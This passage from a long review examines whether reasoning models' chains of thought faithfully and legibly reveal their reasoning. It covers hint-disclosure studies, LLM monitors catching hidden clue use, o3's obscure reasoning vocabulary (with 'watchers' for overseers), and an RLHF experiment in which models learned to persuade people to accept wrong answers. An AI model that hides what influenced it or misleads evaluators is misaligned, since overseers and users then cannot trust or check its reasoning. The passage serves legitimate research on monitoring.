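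Young regards both readings as defensible, and they serve different readers. The mention of the professor is enough for someone who wants a warning, but the explanation misleads someone who wants a true account of the answer, because the model chose a different option when nobody mentioned a professor. Neither figure has been checked against human judgments, and Young advises against comparing rates from studies with different judges. For example, DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen's study and 75% or 95% in Young's, though Young's hints were also more explicit and the model may have been updated in between.

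Where the reader looks matters at least as much. By a rough keyword count in *Lie to Me*, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Someone who read only the final answers would have learned of the hint from some of these models and never from others. OpenAI's tests of Astra, however, suggest that final answers disclose more than they used to, so this gap may depend on how a developer trains the final answer.

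### Hints that need no reasoning

The main objection to all these results is that a model can use such a hint without any written reasoning, because reading "the answer is B" and choosing B takes no intermediate steps. We can therefore learn little from a model's failure to mention the hint about problems it can solve only by writing out the steps. Emmons and colleagues argue that for those problems the reasoning has to appear in the chain of thought.

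The objection also undermines the comparison between MMLU and GPQA, because a harder question does not make the hint harder to use. If anything, it gives the model more reason to rely on the hint instead of solving the problem, which leaves no reasoning about the problem to disclose. A test of the objection would need hints that are themselves hard to use.

METR did this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B. To rule out guessing, it collected 199 difficult mathematics problems with whole-number answers and kept, for each model, only those the model failed in all ten attempts. It then wrote 131 clues that revealed the answer more or less directly. One was a programmer's note giving the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. A model that solves one of these problems after seeing the clue has almost certainly used it.

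For each clue, METR measured how often the model could work out the answer without writing out any reasoning. METR classed a clue as trivial if this rate was 99% or higher, and as requiring a chain of thought if it was 1% or lower. The three clues METR copied from Anthropic's tests were trivial for every model.

METR used two standards of faithfulness. The strict standard requires the model to acknowledge in its chain of thought that it used a clue, while the relaxed one requires only that the chain show every major step from the clue to the answer. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2". A model that claims to have dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, and later adds 7 to get 23, fails the strict standard because it gives a false origin for the calculation, but passes the relaxed one because it shows all the steps.

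Among 21,272 responses to clues that required written reasoning, METR found three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard, and it could not rule out that the model had solved those three problems honestly. By the strict standard, the models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues. So when a model needs written reasoning to use a clue, it nearly always writes out the steps, but it does not always explain where they came from.

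Another model may be able to tell when a solver relied on a clue. METR gave OpenAI's o3 the problem and the solver's full response, but not the clue, and asked whether the solver had worked the problem out honestly. It identified 99.3% of the responses that relied on a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the honest ones. Even when the clues were trivial, it caught about 99%. A chain of thought that jumps to the answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious whether or not it mentions a clue.

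These figures probably make the models look somewhat better than they are. Without a push, the models often ignored the clues, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. METR therefore had to write an unnatural prompt that pushed the models to use the clues, which may also have led them to say more. The honest responses came from easier problems and different prompts, which could have helped o3 distinguish them from the dishonest ones. METR presents the work as a study of how complexity affects disclosure, not as proof that monitoring works in practice. A clue that was complex for these models may be trivial for a newer one.

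### Influence that runs through the text

An influence can also act on reasoning that the model needs. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, looked for this without planting hints. They gave models patient records with 22 pieces of information and asked them to pick one of ten thyroid conditions. Then they deleted one piece at a time, such as the patient's sex, and sampled at least 1,000 chains of thought with and without it.

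Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model reaches the correct diagnosis in 50% of its chains when the record gives the patient's sex and in 40% when it doesn't. The model can manage 40% without that information, so at least 10 of every 50 correct answers, or 20%, owe something to it. In general, if p₁ and p₀ are the rates of correct answers with and without the item, the minimum share is

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

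If chains of thought report their main influences, at least 20% of the correct ones should give sex as a reason. If only 2% do, the model reports the influence at a tenth of the minimum rate.

Bürger and colleagues then restricted the count to cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a chain of thought. In these cases, the model could not have written its reasoning to justify an answer it already had. For Qwen3-8B, sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry labeled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The model almost never gave either as a reason in its chain of thought. On a second medical task, it also underreported the influence of age and sex.

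Bürger and colleagues also tested whether the model needed to write only for some other part of the task, such as interpreting the laboratory values, and added the effect of sex silently at the end. They took chains written without the item, stopped each at the point where the answer had settled, inserted the item into the record and asked for a diagnosis with the earlier reasoning held fixed. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence must therefore have worked by changing the reasoning as the model wrote it.

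Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, had reached a similar result with planted hints. They took reasoning that had been influenced by a hint but didn't mention it, and gave it back to the model with the question, this time without the hint. With the professor hint, the reasoning made the hinted answer more likely in all three of the small models they first tested, presumably because it argued for that answer. They conclude that such reasoning is incomplete rather than unfaithful, since every explanation leaves something out.

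The distinction is fair, but their other evidence for it is weaker. They sampled many chains per question and found that one model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, mentioned the professor at least once in 16 attempts about 90% of the time. A model that randomly mentions the professor in 13% of its chains would reach the same figure, yet a reader who sees a single chain would have only a 13% chance of seeing the mention. Their automatic judge was also poor, since only 36% of the mentions it reported were real and it found only 31% of the real ones. However, their results on other measures of faithfulness held when they kept only chains without any of the hint's words.

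The thyroid result is fairly easy to reconcile with METR's. Decoding a clue takes several steps devoted to the clue, which the model has to write out somewhere. The patient's sex can influence a diagnosis without any steps of its own, by making one diagnosis seem a little more natural at many points in an argument about hormone levels. Bürger and colleagues suggest that an influence will become visible once a model must spend enough consecutive steps on it, which would cover METR's clues. METR expected simple influences, such as an applicant's sex or race in a résumé review, to escape notice. Nobody has yet tested the boundary between these two kinds of influence, and the largest model in the 2026 study had 31 billion parameters.

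For explanations of hard problems, this makes a low disclosure rate less alarming than it first appears, and a high one less reassuring. If a model needs a long derivation to solve a problem, it will probably write the derivation out, whether or not it mentions a professor's opinion that influenced it. But it may leave out why it preferred one approach or conclusion to another. As with the pairing argument, that omission does little harm in a proof whose steps the reader can check. In a diagnosis, the reader relies on how the model weighed the evidence, and the unmentioned influence may be what a doctor would want to question.

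## Whether training for correct answers makes reasoning unreadable

A doctor can question the reasoning behind a diagnosis only if the text is readable. Outcome-based reinforcement learning does not guarantee this, because the reward depends only on the answer. Kirchner and colleagues found that a model's solutions became unintelligible under such training, but they used grade-school problems and a single text served as both working and solution. The evidence on large reasoning models is more mixed. DeepSeek found that one of its own models wrote poorly readable reasoning, and trained the successor to write more clearly. In the best-known independent study of unreadable reasoning, a badly configured server turned out to have caused part of the unreadability.

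### How DeepSeek made R1 readable

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two reasoning models that the Chinese company DeepSeek built on the same base model. For one of them, R1-Zero, the researchers skipped the usual step of training on worked examples, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They rewarded it for correct answers and for marking where its reasoning began and ended, but set no conditions on the reasoning itself. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew much longer, but they were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

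Guo and colleagues suggest that the switching came from the base model's training data, which was mostly in those two languages. If so, reinforcement learning did not create the habit, but it gave the model no reason to drop it either. For each question, the model made 16 attempts, and training compared each attempt's reward r with those of the whole group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

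Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Correct attempts at a question all get the same A, however they are written.

For the second model, R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward, the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. The following example uses invented numbers and groups of four attempts. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The example omits the format reward because it is the same for every attempt.

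| Four invented attempts at one question | A without the language reward | A with it |
|---|---|---|
| All correct, two fully in English and two 80% in English | 0, 0, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Two correct and 80% in English, two wrong and fully in English | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |

In the second row, the correct attempts earn a higher reward than the incorrect ones, 1.8 against 1.0, despite their mixed language. In the first row, the attempts differ only in language. Because the formula divides by the spread of the rewards, that difference of 0.2 affects the model as much as the difference between right and wrong does in the second row. The added reward therefore has the most influence on questions the model has already mastered.

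This reward checks only which language the words are in, so a chain of random English words would get the full reward. R1's readability in other respects came from the examples it was trained on. DeepSeek collected chains of thought from R1-Zero and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. R1 was first trained to imitate several thousand of these. Even after a round of reinforcement learning with the language reward, its output was sometimes "chaotic and difficult to read". When DeepSeek gathered about 600,000 reasoning examples for the next stage, it removed any with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.

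R1-Zero also presented only its final answer, without a solution for the reader. To make training examples for R1, its developers had another model write a clear solution from the chain of thought, with instructions not to add any steps missing from the original.

### What readability cost

Guo and colleagues report that the language reward slightly lowered performance when they tested it separately, but they kept it because people prefer text in one language. Their scores for successive versions of the model show a larger drop earlier, just after it learned from the rewritten examples.

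| Test | R1-Zero | After the readable examples | After reinforcement learning with the language reward | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese high-school olympiad (CNMO 2024) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 65.9% |

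DeepSeek's researchers attribute the drop in reasoning performance to the small number of examples, and further training made up much of it. The final R1 beat R1-Zero on AIME and on programming but stayed below it on the olympiad and the science questions. These differences do not measure how much readability reduced performance, because R1 was also trained on much other material, including writing and general conversation. Only the separate test of the language reward isolates one cause, and it covers whether the reasoning stays in one language, which is a much weaker requirement than whether a reader can check it.

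R1's chains of thought read like a person thinking aloud partly because DeepSeek wanted them to. Its researchers say that users find first-person reasoning more engaging, and that R1's reasoning uses "I" more often than R1-Zero's, which tended to use "we" or avoid the first person. They warn that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should. R1-Zero is therefore better evidence of what training for correct answers does to reasoning when the developer doesn't also shape how it reads. R1 shows that a developer can restore much of the lost readability while keeping strong performance.

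### Fourteen models on science questions

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) examines how common unreadable reasoning is. Jose gave questions from GPQA Diamond to ten reasoning models (R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3-235B and six Claude models) and four models he classed as non-reasoning, including DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with R1. He removed the answer options to make the questions harder.

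GPT-4o then graded the text for illegibility in pieces of about 5,000 characters, giving higher scores to less readable text. Jose's examples come from R1's attempt to count the possible products of a chemical reaction. A passage of ordinary deliberation scored 1, and a slightly condensed one scored 3. A passage that scored 5 was still about the chemistry but contained a stray "Sibelius". One that scored 8 began "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one". Jose considers text that scores above 5 difficult to monitor.

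By this measure, every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible chains of thought, but their final answers were always readable. DeepSeek-V3 almost never wrote illegibly, which Jose took as a sign that reinforcement learning was the cause. A reasoning model's size had little to do with whether it wrote this way. Chains were less legible in their later parts and on harder questions.

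If the last finding were right, it would be worrying for readers who cannot solve the problem themselves, because the text would not help them on the questions where they need it most. It would matter less if the model did not need the strange passages to reach its answer. Jose tested this with QwQ, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He cut each chain of thought at the first piece that scored 6 or more, gave the model only the text before the cut, and asked for an immediate answer. Wrong answers rose by 36%.

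Reporting the effect as an increase in wrong answers can make it look smaller than it is. Suppose a model gets 60 out of 100 questions wrong. A 36% increase in wrong answers brings that to about 82, so correct answers fall from 40 to about 18, a loss of more than half. Jose accordingly describes accuracy as "dropping heavily" in a summary of the test.

The bigger problem is that the test discards everything after the first unreadable piece, even if later pieces are readable. Suppose a chain has eight pieces that score 1, 2, 2, 3, 7, 2, 6 and 7. The test keeps only the first four, so it loses the readable sixth piece, which may contain the decisive step. A commenter on Jose's post made this objection. Jose repeated the test with smaller pieces of 500 characters and got similar results, but the problem remains because he still discarded everything after the first unreadable one.

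Removing reasoning text can also lower a model's performance for reasons unrelated to the text's content. Caleb Biddulph, another commenter, had studied a model that judged loan applications and wrote reasoning he considered useless. When he made it answer immediately, its performance fell from 99.5% to 81.3%, which he attributed to the unfamiliar format. To separate the effect of format from that of content, commenters suggested deleting only the nonsensical words and retraining the model on the cleaned chains. One was 90% confident that accuracy would drop by no more than 3%. Jose expected a bigger drop for the least readable models, but he had not run the experiment.

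Jose also ran a second test that avoids these problems because it leaves the chains as they are. He sampled 100 answers from QwQ to every question and measured the correlation between legibility and correctness within each question. Comparing readable and unreadable chains across questions would mislead, since hard questions may produce both worse text and more wrong answers. The correlation was positive for some questions and negative for others, with an average of r = 0.061. A correlation that small accounts for less than 0.4% of the variation in correctness.

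Jose concludes that QwQ makes some use of its strange text but reasons no better with it than in plain language. He suggests the strange text may arise because reinforcement learning rewards the entire chain when the answer is right, including words that didn't contribute to the answer. If he is right, training a model to write clearly should reduce its accuracy only slightly, which is roughly what DeepSeek found with its language reward.

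### The same code on another server

R1 is an open-weight model, so many companies run it on their own servers and sell access. Jose reached these companies through OpenRouter, a service that passes each request to one of them. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist had used R1 in the same way and found its reasoning fluent even on long, hard problems. But badly configured servers sometimes made the model lapse into a jumble of unrelated words, which nostalgebraist calls "token soup". This looked very much like Jose's examples.

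For *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist used Jose's code to rerun R1 on the same first 100 questions, with three samples each and GPT-4o as the grader. The only intended change was the hosting company. Jose had used Targon, which no longer offered R1. The first attempt used Azure and Novita, but Azure often returned no final answer, so nostalgebraist repeated the run with Novita alone.

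| | Targon (Jose's run) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Standard deviation of illegibility | 2.14 | 0.76 |
| Correct | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

With Novita, no chain scored above 5, and the three that scored 5 contained complicated chemical notation or repetition rather than gibberish. With Targon, 60 chains had scored 7 or more, and 42 of those led to wrong answers.

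Hosting companies often store a model's parameters at reduced precision to save memory, and Jose had suspected that this was why some returned cleaner text. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, though, both companies used the same 8-bit precision. The better results with Novita are a stronger argument against his explanation, because a damaged copy of a model is unlikely to outperform an intact one. Most of the improvement came from answers that went from wrong to at least partially correct. With about 300 answers per run, the four-point rise in fully correct answers could easily be chance, but the fall of more than eleven points in wrong answers probably is not.

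The rerun also includes a more striking comparison, which deserves less weight. On the questions where Targon's text had been least readable, Targon's answers were wrong 78% of the time and Novita's 48%. But nostalgebraist chose those questions because Targon had done badly on them. If some of that was bad luck, a second run on Targon would have looked better too.

In a reply to the post, Jose called the rerun "pretty convincing" and accepted that faulty servers had contaminated his results and that his paper therefore lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He said he should have compared the companies' performance instead of relying on OpenRouter's labels. A run on DeepSeek's own servers would have been the ideal check, but the company no longer offered R1 there.

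### What remains of the evidence

The claim that R1 often writes gibberish does not hold. The finding about harder questions is also in doubt, at least where it depends on R1. A server fault that gets worse as the text gets longer would make the end of a chain less readable than the beginning, and it would affect hard questions more because models write more on them. Jose reported this pattern, but the fault would produce it even if R1's training had nothing to do with it.

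His comparisons between models are less informative for the same reason. DeepSeek-V3 does not write long chains of thought, so a fault of this kind would have had less chance to develop. The Claude models run only on servers that Anthropic or its partners control, whereas the open models ran on the servers of whichever company answered the request. Some of the difference between Claude and the other models may therefore come from hosting.

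There is less reason to doubt the two QwQ experiments. Nostalgebraist did not rerun them, and Jose thinks they are less sensitive to the choice of company, though he says he is not confident of this. He also maintains that unreadable text can help a model even if readable text would help it more. The near-zero correlation does not contradict this, because it comes from comparing more readable chains with less readable ones, without any comparison to answers given without reasoning.

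The evidence for R1-Zero doesn't depend on outside hosting, because DeepSeek reported the model's poor readability from its own training. The same is true of the evidence for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Jose quotes a joint paper by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, in which o3 writes sentences such as "Now lighten disclaim overshadow overshadow intangible." Nostalgebraist, who is skeptical about R1, accepts that o3's reasoning often ends up like this but considers it different from token soup. The model keeps reusing a small set of words, and a reader can learn what some of them mean. "Watchers", for example, seems to refer to human overseers. Jose points out that a reader would have to see other examples to know this, and that the paper's authors could not tell which words mattered in many of the passages.

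"Unreadable" therefore covers several kinds of text. A translator could follow R1-Zero's switches between English and Chinese, and someone who had studied enough of o3's reasoning could work out part of its private vocabulary. Token soup may have no meaning at all. A single illegibility score does not distinguish between these cases, although the first two can carry reasoning that the answer depends on.

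### Graders that disagree

These studies depend on a language model to judge what a person could read. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026), an April post on the forum LessWrong, describes failed attempts to reproduce illegible reasoning in open models and the limits of using a language model as the judge. According to a comment under Jose's post that summarizes this work, scores were not very consistent from one grader to another, and graders may have penalized Chinese words that made sense in context. Others had also told Jose that his grader gave inflated scores to reasoning that was readable but hard to follow.

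The comment describes another experiment with QwQ, in which the commenter gave the model a complete chain of thought, sampled several answers, and compared their accuracy with the model's usual accuracy on that question. Chains that GPT-4o had graded as less legible led to more correct answers. The effect disappeared when the comparison controlled for length, so the likely explanation is that longer chains are both more useful and harder to read.

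Emmons and colleagues got a much more favorable result for R1 and Qwen3-235B, two of the models in Jose's study. Their two scores are based on fixed descriptions.

| Score | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Fully understandable and entirely in the language of the question | All the reasoning needed to reach the answer |
| 3 | Mostly understandable, with occasional difficult phrases | Most of the steps |
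| 2 | Parts make no sense, or the text mixes languages | Several important steps missing |
| 1 | Mostly unintelligible | Only a few relevant steps |
| 0 | Gibberish, or in a different language | None of the steps |

They averaged the scores over four sets of difficult problems and converted them to percentages. To check whether the grader favored its own text, they regraded everything with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model from the same family.

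| Model | Legibility (Gemini 2.5 Pro as grader) | Legibility (Flash as grader) | Coverage (Pro) | Coverage (Flash) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 99.9% | 97.9% | 98.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.7% | 99.6% | 96.7% | 96.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 97.8% | 98.1% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.3% | 93.6% | 95.3% | 94.0% |

Emmons and colleagues see no substantial difference between the graders, and both graders rank the models in the same order for legibility. For Qwen3-235B, however, one legibility score is 97.3% and the other is 93.6%. A model would get the first score if about one chain in nine lost a point, and the second if about one in four did. The two graders come from the same company and used the same instructions, so graders with less in common might well disagree more.

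Even so, the main grader gave no chain of thought less than 2 for legibility, which is hard to reconcile with Jose's original results for R1. Part of the gap could be because Emmons and colleagues graded only correct answers, since most of R1's worst chains on Targon had led to wrong ones. But 18 of the 60 had led to answers that were at least partially correct, so the restriction would not have hidden the problem completely. Both this study and the rerun are consistent with R1 writing readable text when it is well configured, with an occasional switch to Chinese.

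The restriction makes the study less useful for judging what happens on harder problems. If a model solves only a few problems in a set, the chains left to grade probably come from the ones that were easiest for it. Emmons and colleagues also combine all four problem sets into one average per model, so their results neither confirm nor contradict Jose's finding that legibility falls as questions get harder.

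For someone checking an answer, gaps in the written reasoning may be a more serious problem than strange wording. The grader found cases in which Qwen3-235B seemed to guess at a crucial step without indicating that it was a guess, or presented a result as recalled from a textbook without explaining it. R1 sometimes left out most of the required calculations, and GPT-OSS-120B sometimes gave a final solution that did not appear in its reasoning. These gaps can all occur in fluent English. Readers notice gibberish immediately but may miss a gap in clear text, especially if they lack the expertise to know that a step is missing.

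### Larger models and longer training at OpenAI

Developers can run a more direct test than outside researchers, because they can train models of different sizes in the same way and examine them during training. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) does both. It measures monitorability, the same property as in the Astra report, with 13 evaluations in 24 settings. Some of these come close to testing whether the reasoning is readable. In one type, experts list the few ways to solve a problem, such as the theorems a solution must use, and the monitor has to work out from the text which steps the model took.

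In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose at first and then changed little. Disclosure of hints followed a similar pattern in Anthropic's earlier experiments. If the chains of thought had turned into gibberish during OpenAI's runs, monitorability should have fallen. OpenAI cautions that these are only two data points and that training on a much larger scale could still harm monitorability. The measure could also miss a moderate loss of readability, because a capable monitor may understand text that a human reader could not.

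To study the effect of model size, OpenAI pretrained a family of models on text, using up to about 100 times as much computation for some as for others. It then gave each model the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and programming. A larger model does more computation per token, so it can do more of its reasoning without putting it into words. The researchers therefore compared the models at equal performance instead of equal lengths of text.

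OpenAI found that a small model that reasons at length can nearly match a large model that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. The small model needs more computation and performs slightly worse, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". Unlike the legibility tax, this comes from choosing a model that has to write more, not from training a model to write more clearly. The result agrees with the earlier finding that larger models rely less on written reasoning for a fixed set of questions. But OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend well, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

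OpenAI has since released much of this test suite and added results for older models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, to its published reports, so outsiders can track monitorability from one model to the next. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), monitorability then fell with GPT-6 Astra. Astra also writes shorter chains of thought, so the fall does not necessarily mean that its text is harder to read.

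## What people learn from, and can judge in, stronger models' explanations

The monitors in OpenAI's tests are language models, but people read explanations too. A reader may want to solve a similar problem alone afterward, follow the text easily, or tell whether the answer is right. Researchers have tested each of these on people, but in separate studies with different models.

### Solving the problem alone afterwards

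If a model gives someone a finished solution, they can copy it without understanding it. Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain*, avoided this by splitting the work into two phases. Their 118 participants first discussed strategies for a problem with a language model, then had to carry out a solution without it. Any benefit from the model in the second phase therefore had to come from what they had learned from the conversation.

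The separation isn't perfect. Someone may carry out a remembered plan without knowing why it works, and someone who already knew how to solve the problem will succeed even after a useless conversation. But the design comes much closer to measuring understanding than asking people whether the model was helpful.

People generally did better after working with models that had higher benchmark scores, but Shi and colleagues call the relationship "notably inconsistent" and report significant outliers. As a hypothetical example, one model might solve 90 of 100 problems by itself while its users go on to solve 50, and another might solve only 70 while its users go on to solve 60. Someone choosing a tutor by benchmark score would then pick the model that helps people less.

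Shi and colleagues conclude that passing on knowledge is a distinct ability, which developers would have to train for specifically. The outliers are good evidence that the ability is distinct, but a study of existing models can't show whether such training would work.

The overall trend is the opposite of what Roytburg and colleagues found with machine readers, where more accurate models tended to have lower transfer utility. Both results can be right, because the readers saw different kinds of text. Roytburg's weaker models received pieces of a chain of thought that was not written for them. Shi's participants talked with a model that addressed them, and they could ask about anything they had missed.

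### Whether models know what people find hard

A strong solver might explain badly because it misjudges which steps need explaining. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of judgment. They showed 21 models about 4,200 exam questions with the correct answers and asked how difficult each question was. The questions came from a US medical licensing exam, Cambridge reading tests, and the reading and mathematics parts of the SAT, a college admission test. The researchers knew each question's difficulty from real students' results.

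They scored the estimates with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the model ranks the questions by difficulty in the same order as the students' results, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The table shows the average score over the four tests for five of the models.

| Model | Accuracy on the questions | Correlation with human difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 43% | 0.04 |
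| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73% | 0.24 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 0.34 |

In Li and colleagues' tables, accuracy and the quality of the difficulty estimates have a correlation of about 0.90 across all 21 models, so models that solve more questions are usually much better at ranking them by difficulty. Li and colleagues conclude that larger scale does not reliably help, but their tables suggest that the link weakens only among the most accurate models. GPT-5 was the most accurate model, but it ranked difficulty less well than GPT-4.1, mostly because of SAT mathematics, where GPT-5 scored 0.25 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.48. On the medical questions, GPT-5 had the best score of any model, although that was only 0.36.

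The proposed explanation is a "curse of knowledge", meaning that a model that can solve nearly every question can't use its own failures to judge which ones people find hard. Of the third of the medical questions that students found hardest, 70.4% were solved by more than 90% of the models. The models also couldn't set their knowledge aside when told to answer as a weak student would. Their accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point.

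The role-play instructions were brief and included no examples of real students' mistakes, which Li and colleagues acknowledge might help. Averaging a model's estimates over four versions of the prompt helped, raising GPT-5's score from 0.34 to 0.47. They attribute this to noise cancelling out rather than to success at imitating students.

None of these models had to explain anything, so the link to Shi's outliers is a guess. It is a better guess for written proofs than for conversations. A poor sense of what people find hard should do more damage when the model has to predict where readers will get stuck than when they can tell it.

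### Text that people find easy to follow

Another group of researchers asked people how easy different kinds of reasoning were to follow, and compared their ratings with how useful the same kinds of text were for training other models. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, used questions about overlapping events. A typical one lists a man's jobs with their dates and asks where else he worked while he was employed at a certain university. They prepared four kinds of text to go with the answers:

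- DeepSeek-R1's own chains of thought, kept only where R1 had answered correctly
- summaries of those chains in under 100 words, written by GPT-4o-mini
- explanations of the answer, which GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same chains
- two-step traces produced by a program, which name the time relation in the question and quote the relevant fact

The researchers recruited 100 people online and showed each group of 25 only one kind of text, with the same five questions. Participants gave ratings from 1 to 5. The fuller account in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) labels the results as medians, but values such as 3.46 look more like averages of whole-number ratings.

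| What people rated | R1's chains | Summaries | Explanations | Program's traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow every step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Understood why the model concluded what it did | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| Saw no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

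R1's chains came last on every measure. The complaint here is mainly that they are long and rambling, which is a different fault from the mixing of languages that DeepSeek tried to train away. The ratings also put the near-perfect legibility score that R1 received from Emmons and colleagues in a different light. A language model can confirm that a text makes sense throughout, and people may still find it exhausting. (The problems were different too, so the gap between the two results can't be read as a measurement of anything.)

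The order was roughly reversed when the texts were used to train models. Bhambri and colleagues trained four small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on each kind of text. R1's chains gave the highest accuracy for every model except Qwen3-8B, and the program's traces gave the lowest. They conclude that developers should stop expecting one text to serve both purposes and should produce separate explanations for users.

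That advice is sensible, but the experiment doesn't show that readability makes text worse for training, because the four kinds of text also differ in length, style and source. A further experiment in the fuller account makes readability an unlikely cause. The researchers had the program write false traces in the same two-step format, which named the wrong time relation and quoted an irrelevant fact, and paired them with correct answers. Qwen3-1.7B reached 63.9% accuracy after training on the false traces, 52.9% after training on the true ones and 60.3% after training without traces. Nobody rated the false traces for clarity, but their format was identical to that of the true ones, so something other than clarity must account for the 11-point gap. With the larger Llama 3.1 8B, the true traces did slightly better than the false ones, and training without traces did best.

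The ratings are also limited because participants didn't have to find any errors in the texts. Bhambri and colleagues group the statement about gaps under "faithfulness", but it is about whether the text seems complete, not about what produced the answer. People are also not necessarily good at seeing what is missing. Participants rated the summaries much better than the full chains for having no major gaps, although a summary normally contains less of the reasoning than the text it condenses. Leaving out false starts makes the argument easier to follow, but a reader looking for the point where it went wrong may need the omitted part.

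A later study did ask people to judge the answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines false trust as the share of wrong answers among those that a user judged to be correct:

false trust = (wrong answers judged correct) / (all answers judged correct)

False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was 41.9% for people who saw reasoning traces and 43.6% for people who saw summaries. These figures depend on how many wrong answers the researchers include. If half of the answers are wrong, someone who believes all of them has a false trust of 50%. The comparison between the two formats is more informative, and it gives no sign that the shorter text helped. People who saw summaries accepted fewer answers, 58.5% against 64.5%, but the answers they accepted were no more likely to be correct.

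### More convincing but no more correct

An often-cited 2024 experiment tested whether training a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) could make people worse at judging it. In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and its predictions serve as the reward for training the first model. If people sometimes approve wrong answers, this training may reinforce whatever persuaded them.

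*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in two tasks. In the reading comprehension task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers and editors, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

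They trained the reading model in two ways, using a reward model that had learned either from people's evaluations of arguments about such questions or from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. For programming there were too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. The students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests, and this stand-in agreed with human verdicts almost as well as two people agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

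Evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions per task from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. The share of correct answers barely changed. The false positive rate in the table is how often evaluators approved a wrong answer, on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
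|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The changes in approval and error rates together show which kind of mistake increased. Approving more wrong answers raises both rates, while rejecting more right answers raises errors but lowers approval. If correctness did not change, wrongly approved answers grew by half the sum of the two rises, and wrongly rejected ones by half the difference. For programming, that gives (14.4 + 14.3)/2, or about 14 points, and almost zero, so nearly all of the new errors were wrong programs that people accepted. For reading with the task-specific reward, wrongly approved answers grew by 10.8 points and wrongly rejected ones by 4.8. The final error rate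 for these evaluators was 58.5%, higher than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

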